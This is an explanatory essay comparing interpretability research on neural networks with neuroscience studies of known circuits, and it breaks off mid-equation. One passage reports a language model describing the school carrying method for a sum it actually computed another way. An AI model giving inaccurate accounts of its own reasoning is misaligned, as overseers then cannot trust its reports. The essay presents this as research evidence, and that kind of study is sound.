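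The network quickly got every training question right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting almost all the others right. Machine-learning researchers call a delayed jump like this grokking. By then the network must have had a method that worked for sums it had never seen, and Nanda and colleagues identified it.

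### Adding on a circle

Anyone who can read a clock can already add modulo 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because the hour hand goes round past the top. Each number is an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles. The network represents a number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$ sets how far round the circle each step goes. The attention block and the neurons then combine the two numbers according to a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

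$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the $c$ with the highest score is the one for which $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113.

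It's easy to work through 7 + 8 modulo 12 by hand. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. The cosine and sine are about −0.87 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.87 for 8. The identities give

$$\cos: (-0.87)(-0.5) - (-0.5)(-0.87) = 0$$
$$\sin: (-0.5)(-0.5) + (-0.87)(-0.87) \approx 1$$

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87 each, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

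With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are about 3° apart, and the next-best answer scores 0.998. The network gets a wider margin by adding up the scores from five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each $k$ puts the numbers in a different order round the circle. For example, answers that differ by 8 are neighbours when $k$ is 14 but almost opposite when $k$ is 35. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

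This explanation does well on all four tests. It takes a few lines to write down and covers every possible question. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose substantially, and when they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The network uses these circles to compute its answers, and the rest of what it contains mostly makes those answers worse.

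The explanation also accounts for the sudden jump. Because the researchers knew what the finished method looked like, they could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes, some 8,000 passes before the network's answers to new questions improved. Training penalised large weights, and the circles produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation requires. The jump came when the penalty removed the memorised answers from the network.

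The neurons' activations contain the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons compute them. Other researchers had listed what such a layer does for every possible input, but the list doesn't help much because it doesn't compress the layer's behavior.

### Networks that add in another way

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many use a different algorithm. They call the earlier method the "clock". It has to multiply $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$, which a network can do with its attention block. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network averaged the two points instead.

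For 7 + 8 modulo 12, the point halfway between 210° and 240° lies at 225°, slightly inside the circle. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is again 3. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because it works by asking which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The score for each answer becomes

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

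The new factor is a weakness because the midpoint of two opposite numbers doesn't determine their sum. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. One such network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its best circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

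The two algorithms give the same answers, but the pizza algorithm predicts weaker scores for some pairs of numbers, depending on the difference between them. In the network with fixed attention, once the researchers had isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. The clock formula's fit was good enough that someone who hadn't considered the pizza algorithm might have accepted the clock as the explanation.

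Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with settings in between, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention became stronger. But these two algorithms, the field's best explanation of how networks do this sum, cover only networks that arrange their numbers in circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly did so, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or stranger curves, which the researchers left for future study.

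This matters for what Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the universality hypothesis, the hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They write that if it were false, attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because every network could have its own procedure for the same task. That seems too strong. The clock and the pizza share most of their parts, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. Researchers could cope with ten designs for each task, but nobody knows whether the unexplained two thirds would add a few more or hundreds.

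### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of how good such an explanation is that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input, and the better they understand it, the shorter the proof should be.

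They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have no layer of neurons, only attention, and get 99.92 per cent of cases right on average. Their method is simple. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, so 50 gets around 40 times as much as 47, and the network then copies whatever it attends to most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that use more or less of this explanation. Three of them compare like this:

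| What the proof relies on | Operations needed | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries all 16.8 million inputs) | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into separate paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also how attention grows with size | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The length of a proof here is the number of operations needed to check it. Trying every input is therefore the longest of the three proofs, with four million times as many operations as the proof in the second row.

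The accuracy figures fall because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A trained network has many small deviations from the explanation. Suppose 100 of them each push a score up or down by 1 at random. Together they will usually shift the score by about 10, but without information about how they are related, a proof must allow for a shift of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

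Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a network can have a short explanation of how it works but no short explanation of why it works so reliably. But requiring an explanation to prove reliability is a harsh standard, since a physicist can explain the pressure in a tyre without proving that the air will never gather on one side. They suggest that future work could look for arguments about the typical case instead. The method also needs an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a helpful reply to a question about a marriage.

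### Tracing a language model's steps

For language models, researchers have had to accept partial explanations. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model at the time.

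The method starts by building a second network, the replacement model, which has features in place of the original's neurons. There are far more features than neurons (30 million features for Haiku), but only a few are active at once. This extends an idea that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, whereas these features compute a layer's output from its input, as the neurons did. Researchers can therefore follow how one feature affects the next.

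The best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50 per cent of cases, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make up the difference exactly, and copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them. The corrected version always gives the original's output on that prompt, whether or not the explanation is right, so evidence for the explanation has to come from interventions on the original model.

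In one of these experiments, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Haiku answers "Austin". The trace shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it identifies the state as an intermediate step. It also seems to rely partly on having memorised the answer as a phrase. Lindsey and colleagues also found that when Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" are often active before the second line begins, and that changing these features changes how the line ends.

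Anthropic's best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. Haiku computes it along two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the total, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the total ends in 5. If the estimate is a range from 88 to 97, only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain sums from what people write about them, but learned to do them by being trained to predict the next token.

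Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. After pruning, a trace often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group features by hand to make a readable diagram. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, people at five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have worked together to replicate and extend the method.

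A more worrying problem is that a trace can look clean and still be wrong about the steps. A feature in the replacement model can send its output to every later layer, so it can compute an answer early and supply it wherever it is needed. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test on a toy network whose real steps were known. The replacement produced the same output but turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the penalty that keeps few features active favored this. In the Dallas case, the trace would run straight from Dallas to Austin even though the model goes through Texas. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but the risk is a good reason to trust traces backed by a successful swap much more than the others.

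### A bag of heuristics

The two paths for 36 + 59 look more like rules of thumb that agree on one number than like a textbook algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four open models, including Llama3-8B. Given the prompt "226 − 68 =", a Llama neuron that is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron does the subtraction, but the neurons' small effects add up, and 158 gets the highest score.

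For example, suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, but only 158 satisfies all three.

The researchers found that Llama needs only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, to do arithmetic nearly as well as it does with all of them. For each of the four operations, they could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule. But they counted a neuron as a match if the cases that activate it overlapped with the rule by as little as 60 per cent, and they had drawn up the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons. Better evidence comes from switching off all the neurons for one rule, which lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 29 points, out of 95, on problems to which the rule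 applies, and by considerably less on other problems.

Whether this explains the model in terms people understand depends on how much they want to do with the explanation. Each rule is easy to understand, but there are many of them. At 3,200 neurons per operation and 60 characters per description, the rules for subtraction would fill about a third of a book. A table of the half a million subtractions up to 1,000 would be about eight times as long, while the method children learn fits on a postcard. Nikankin and colleagues place the model somewhere between following an algorithm and memorising answers.

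But somebody who had read all 3,200 rules still couldn't easily say which sums the model will get wrong. On average, more rules apply to the sums it gets wrong than to those it gets right, although the researchers had guessed that it fails when too few apply. The total push towards the right number was slightly weaker when the model got a sum wrong. By de Regt's standard, that people should be able to see roughly what follows, the rules give a much weaker understanding than the clock does. If Olmo 3 compares decimals in the same way, counting digits may be one rule among hundreds. "It counts the digits" would then be true, but would predict the mistake only when the other rules don't outweigh that one.

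Llama3-8B receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input isn't split into the digits that the school method works through column by column. A model that received each digit as a separate token might learn something closer to that method.

### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can also change the network instead of the tools. OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares these sparse models with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest sufficient circuit was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Deleting only that circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits are also necessary for the tasks.

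A 16-fold reduction could turn a diagram with 800 connections into one with 50, which is much easier to read. Since the sparse models do the same tasks about as well, the reduction also suggests that much of the complexity in ordinary networks comes from how engineers train them rather than from the tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

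All of these sparse models are small, and people mostly want explanations of large models that already exist. OpenAI's researchers have tried to link sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model together with layers, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. If the bridges are accurate, an explanation of the sparse model may help explain the ordinary one. But the sparse model is then another kind of replacement model and, as in circuit tracing, it could produce the same output as the ordinary model through different steps.

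### Better tools, or easier tasks

An optimist can read this record as the early progress of a new method. Circuit tracing doesn't yet explain attention, and its features miss part of what the neurons do, but researchers can work on both problems. In about two years, they have gone from explaining how a toy network adds numbers to explaining how a commercial model writes rhymes.

A sceptic will reply that researchers succeed where the task had a short algorithm to begin with. A programmer could add modulo 113 or find the largest of four numbers in one line of code. Finding the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two steps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work on modular addition to related mathematical problems, remarks that the method with circles, known as the Fourier method, is elegant but specific to that task. On this view, better tools would not explain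 the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight, because the network handles those prompts without a short algorithm.

Both views predict the failures, so the failures alone can't decide between them. Subtraction is more informative. It has a short algorithm, yet Llama learned thousands of partial rules instead. This counts against the optimists, because it shows that a network may not learn a short algorithm even when the task has one. But it also counts against the sceptics, because researchers still made progress in explaining how Llama subtracts, although their explanation was longer and rougher than a short algorithm.

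Researchers could test this fairly by fixing a list of prompts in advance, including some that nobody expects to be easy, and publishing the share they can explain to a stated fidelity each time the tools improve. The optimists would have a strong case if the share kept rising while the explanations stayed short, and the sceptics would have one if the share rose only because the explanations got longer.

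The best-known sceptical case is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 article by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. They argue that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI models behave, because researchers mistakenly assume that a model can be reduced to a mechanism a person could hold in mind. In their view, large models are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions, and such systems can rarely be reduced in this way. They liken the task to compressing an enormous file into a few pages without losing anything important. They would rather work from the top down, by finding patterns across a model's activations that correspond to properties such as honesty, and learning to monitor and adjust them.

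Their point about compression seems right for a whole model, for the reasons Lillicrap and Kording give. It is less convincing for single behaviours, where the Texas features are short to describe and the model demonstrably uses them. Working from the top down also has the problem of fidelity, since a pattern that goes with honesty in a thousand test cases may stand for something else, such as a formal tone.

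Neel Nanda, whose explanation of modular addition did much to make the complete reverse-engineering of models look feasible, has moved some way towards the sceptics. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, he and his team at Google DeepMind explain that they have largely stopped attempting this. They now choose a practical problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method that might work, and judge it by measurable progress on a task, accepting partial understanding if it helps.

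This is sensible for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop Olmo 3 from making mistakes with decimals could train a simple detector on its activations to flag risky comparisons and send them to a calculator. The detector could work very well even if its makers had no idea how the model compares decimals.

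## What neuroscience has explained where the circuit is known

Many neuroscientists believe that a shortage of data is holding them back. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this belief on a microprocessor, a machine that people already understand. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that researchers needed good data to tell whether their methods of analysis worked, but needed tested methods to tell whether the data would be useful. To escape this circular problem, he and Kording used a machine whose workings they knew, so that they could compare the methods' results with the right answer.

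### A games console treated as a brain

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A simulator built from this map runs the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, treated each game as a behaviour, and counted a transistor switching on as a spike.

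Computer science students learn how a processor works in their first courses. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers from its registers (small storage locations) to a unit that adds them. That unit is built from simpler adders, the adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. A useful method should lead a researcher towards at least some of this explanation.

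They first looked at the wiring, using an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by their connections and positions. The types made some sense, since one contained transistors that store a value and another contained transistors that control the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not show what any of these circuits compute.

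Jonas and Kording next simulated lesions by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 no game worked. Another 200 stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong belong to adders and other general-purpose parts, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were specific to that game. Perhaps Donkey Kong uses an instruction while starting up that the other two games don't, and a fourth game might need it as well.

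Neuroscientists often describe a cell by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the circuit diagram shows that the five in the (published) examples have no direct role in setting it. Both the firing and the brightness probably changed with the stage of the game.

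Finally, they analysed all the transistors together with a method of dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals by a few. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. The method looks for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, such that

$$X \approx WH$$

Here $H$ holds six patterns of activity over time, and $W$ records how strongly each transistor shows each pattern. With 100,000 moments, $X$ has 351 million entries, while $W$ and $H$ together have about 620,000. When Jonas and Kording compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, they found patterns that followed the chip's clock and one that followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but finding them doesn't show what the chip computes on each tick of the clock. A recording of a system can therefore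 be summarized with far fewer numbers without the summary explaining the system.

The chip does have a short explanation, but these analyses failed to find it. More data wouldn't have helped, because the data were already complete. Jonas and Kording think the most obvious help would have come from better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also think lesions would be more informative if experimenters controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out.

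### Whether a chip is a fair test

The obvious objection is that a small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved. A brain has hundreds of types of neuron, works in parallel, tolerates noise and damage, and changes as it learns. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* illustrates the difference with an experiment in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of cells in larval zebrafish. The damage changed how the fish swam but didn't make them crash like a computer. Some swam less vigorously, and some swam more often after losing cells in an area that researchers had thought important for swimming.

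Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has only a few thousand parts, all of one type, and no noise, and they could manipulate any part of it. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to give more meaningful results on a brain.

This is a good reason not to trust an untested method, but one difference favours brains. A processor uses the same adder for every game, so looking for the part that belongs to one behaviour is bound to mislead. Jonas and Kording themselves write that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. Where cells are specialised, silencing one and watching the animal may be quite informative. Benster adds that the chip study left out direct stimulation. Someone who could set the inputs of a few transistors and read the outputs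 would soon learn how a gate works, then an adder. But a researcher trying this in a brain would first have to know which groups of cells to treat as modules.

### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), which addressed a gap in that map, suggests that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough.

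*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the map predicts the worm's signals. The researchers activated neurons in the head one at a time with a brief pulse of light and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Using strict criteria, they found that a signal passed reliably in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent. Many directly connected neurons didn't respond to each other.

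A signal can also travel by indirect routes, so the researchers simulated the whole network from its wiring and compared the simulated responses with the real ones. They measured agreement with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The predictions from the wiring scored below 0. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger real ones, so the map wasn't useless, but it was a poor guide to how strongly any particular neuron would respond.

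One difficulty is that a map of synapses doesn't give their strength and doesn't always show whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. When Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their own measurements, the agreement improved but remained poor. Another difficulty is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should hardly have responded. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, the responses were weak or absent. They found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

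The worms were immobilised and came from a strain that is less active than normal, and some of the disagreement could come from the simulation. But the strong signals from RID don't depend on the simulation. Measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Jonas and Kording could simulate the 6502 chip from its wiring only because they already knew what a transistor does, whereas the worm's wiring map comes with no equivalent description of what its neurons do.

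Researchers may have more success explaining one part of the worm at a time. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core set of neurons that control movement. A modest finding that a person can understand is that, without any stimulus, the model's forward neurons settle at higher activity than its reversing neurons, so the circuit is biased towards moving forward.

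### Predicting a fly's brain from its wiring

In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned most of it into a working model by treating every neuron as the same simple device. Its voltage $v$ and its incoming signal $g$ change according to

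$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

with $T = 20$ and $\tau = 5$ milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, $g$ rises by 0.275 millivolts for every excitatory synapse between the two cells, or falls by as much for every inhibitory one. If the voltage climbs from its resting value of −52 to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires too. Because the signal fades faster than the voltage can follow, only about 16 per cent of it ever reaches the voltage. A resting neuron therefore fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at once.

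The researchers were free to adjust only the figure of 0.275. They took the other constants from earlier work and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

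Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions on live flies, and 91 per cent were correct. That figure is slightly inflated, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies extend the proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. But the model predicted that 11 of the screened types would cause extension, and 10 of them did, while a random choice of 11 would have included one or two.

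The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e inhibits MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Experiments on flies confirmed both effects. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

The model's assumptions suggest why it sometimes failed. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it did not have this effect in the model. Phantom probably inhibits another inhibitory cell, which releases the feeding circuit. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting an inhibitory cell that is already silent has no effect. The model also failed for a cell type called Usnea, which probably relies on drifting chemicals of the kind that mattered in the worm.

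Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with the missing constants differently. They modelled the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which reduced the unknown constants to 734. They then trained the model to detect motion in film clips, assuming that this is the circuit's function, and used no recordings from a fly's neurons in training.

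The predictions agreed with most of what 26 earlier studies had measured. Across the models, the typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types that researchers already knew to prefer either brightening or darkening. The models also showed that neurons called T4 and T5 respond to motion in particular directions. It takes only a few lines to explain how a T4 cell does this. In the subtype that prefers upward motion, light from the middle of the cell's field of view excites it quickly, while light from just above inhibits it after a delay. An edge moving upwards crosses the middle first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards starts the inhibition first, so the two signals overlap and largely cancel.

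But when the researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, not all of them reached this solution. In some, the same cell preferred downward motion, and in others it preferred no direction. The average error was 5.297 for the group with the correct preference and 5.316 for the group with the reversed one, a difference of less than half a per cent. The wiring and the task had narrowed the possibilities to a few, but choosing between them required a measurement from a real fly. Knowing this cell's preferred direction also settled whether two of its input cells preferred light or dark.

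Other researchers have looked for smaller pieces in the whole connectome. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) finds that, in a simplified linear model, the fly's brain behaves like many small groups of neurons that hardly affect each other. If this is right, the brain is nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, although short paths connect almost any two of its neurons. Nobody has yet confirmed the finding by stimulating the groups. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that six types of visual cell help flies see shapes. Because the predictions came before the recordings, they will fairly test how much a person can read from a connectome.

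Several groups have since tried to connect the model brain to a body. The start-up Eon Systems claimed in March 2026 to have done this with a whole fly brain, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* points out that Eon's brain model is based on Shiu's and that the new part, the link to the body, was unreleased. After the connectome of a male fly came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos whose code he could check didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw and had learned only one music track.

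In November, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia made a more careful attempt, linking a map of the fly's nerve cord to 96 simulated leg muscles and thousands of simulated sensory bristles. According to a Chinese news report, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), cells that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord showed much the same activity when the digital fly turned as they do in living flies. Activating these cells while the digital fly walked straight ahead made it turn. The researchers presented the work at a conference but had not yet released the model. Even if the model proves accurate, it will simulate how flies turn but not yet explain it.

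### Many circuits, one rhythm

Crabs and lobsters have a group of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the muscles of the stomach. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire in turn. Pacemaker cells fire a burst and silence the others. When the burst ends, a cell called LP recovers first and fires. The PY cells then recover and silence LP, and the pacemaker fires again. Biologists have known this wiring for decades.

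Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked in 2004 how precise the constants in such a circuit have to be. They built a model with three cells and seven synapses and simulated more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some of these circuits differed greatly, and a synapse could be strong in one and almost absent in another.

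Newer models have the same property, which biologists call degeneracy. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes model circuits whose cells start and stop firing in the same order, although 7 of their 15 constants vary over more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. But some constants matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) finds that changes to the synapses disrupt the rhythm less than changes to the cells' own electrical properties.

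Degeneracy makes it risky to build a model from averages. Suppose a circuit needs the product of two constants to be 100. In this invented example, one healthy animal has constants of 5 and 20, and another has 20 and 5. Their averages are 12.5 and 12.5, which give a product of about 156, so a model of the average animal would fail. A neuroscientist who accurately measured each constant in a different animal could also end up with a circuit that no animal has.

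The rhythm can still be explained. The account of bursts, silencing and recovery is short and true of all these circuits, but its scope is limited. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing circuits can reveal differences that don't show in their normal output. For example, two crabs with the same rhythm may respond differently to a drug, and a scientist would need the constants to explain why. Similarly, networks that add by the clock algorithm and those that add by the pizza algorithm both give the right answers, so researchers had to look beyond the answers to tell the methods apart.

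### A compass in the fly's brain

The fly also provides one of neuroscience's best short explanations. The cells that track the fly's heading divide a ring of tissue in the middle of its brain into 16 wedges. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman published recordings of these cells from flies that walked on a ball while watching a virtual scene. At any moment the cells in one part of the ring were active, and as a fly turned, this bump of activity moved round the ring like a compass needle. The bump kept roughly the right position for a while even in the dark, when the fly had only its own movements to go by.

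Three ingredients explain most of this. Cells that are active together excite each other, which keeps the bump alive. They also cause inhibition around the rest of the ring, which prevents a second bump. Two further sets of cells connect back to the ring with a shift, one set clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When the fly turns, the set for that direction becomes more active and pushes the bump along. The position $\theta$ of the bump therefore changes roughly as

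$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \omega\,\Delta t$$

where $\omega$ is the turning speed and $\Delta t$ the time that has passed. Small errors add up, which is why the bump drifts in the dark, and the sight of a landmark corrects it. Like the network that does modular addition, the fly adds by moving round a circle.

The intervention test supports this explanation. When experimenters used light to create a bump at a new place on the ring, the old one disappeared. When they stimulated the cells that push the bump, it moved. The wiring also fits the explanation, and Shiu and colleagues mention that a model much like theirs reproduced the ring's behaviour. In *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to predict what flies look at when they navigate.

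Theorists had proposed ring-shaped networks of this kind in the 1990s to explain cells in rats that fire when the animal faces a certain way, so researchers studying the fly knew what to look for. Jonas and Kording say the same would be true of someone studying a processor who knew that processors contain adders. Heading was also easier to study than most things that brains represent, because it is a single number and the cells lie in order around a physical ring.

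### Single cells and populations

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on cells deep in the brains of people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired for various photographs of the actor Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all for photographs of other people. Another fired for pictures of Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and for her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells.

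A cell like this may seem to stand for one person only because the experiment didn't test the other concepts it responds to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each cell responds to one concept in 500 and that a person knows 30,000. Each cell then responds to 60 concepts. In a session with pictures of 100 different concepts, most cells won't respond to anything, and about nine in ten of those that do will respond to exactly one, so they will appear to have a single meaning. The discoverers didn't claim that one cell is enough to recognise a person, and nobody has shown that a patient who lost the cell would stop recognising Jennifer Aniston.

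Many other cells have mixed selectivity, and respond to combinations such as what an animal has just seen and what it has to do next. In the artificial neuron for cats and cars, the mixture looked like a nuisance, but mixing can be useful. Suppose a monkey must press a button for a red square or a blue circle, but not for a red circle or a blue square. Let $x$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let $y$ be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A downstream cell that adds up $ax + by$ and fires above a threshold $t$ would need

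$$a > t, \qquad b > t, \qquad a + b < t, \qquad 0 < t$$

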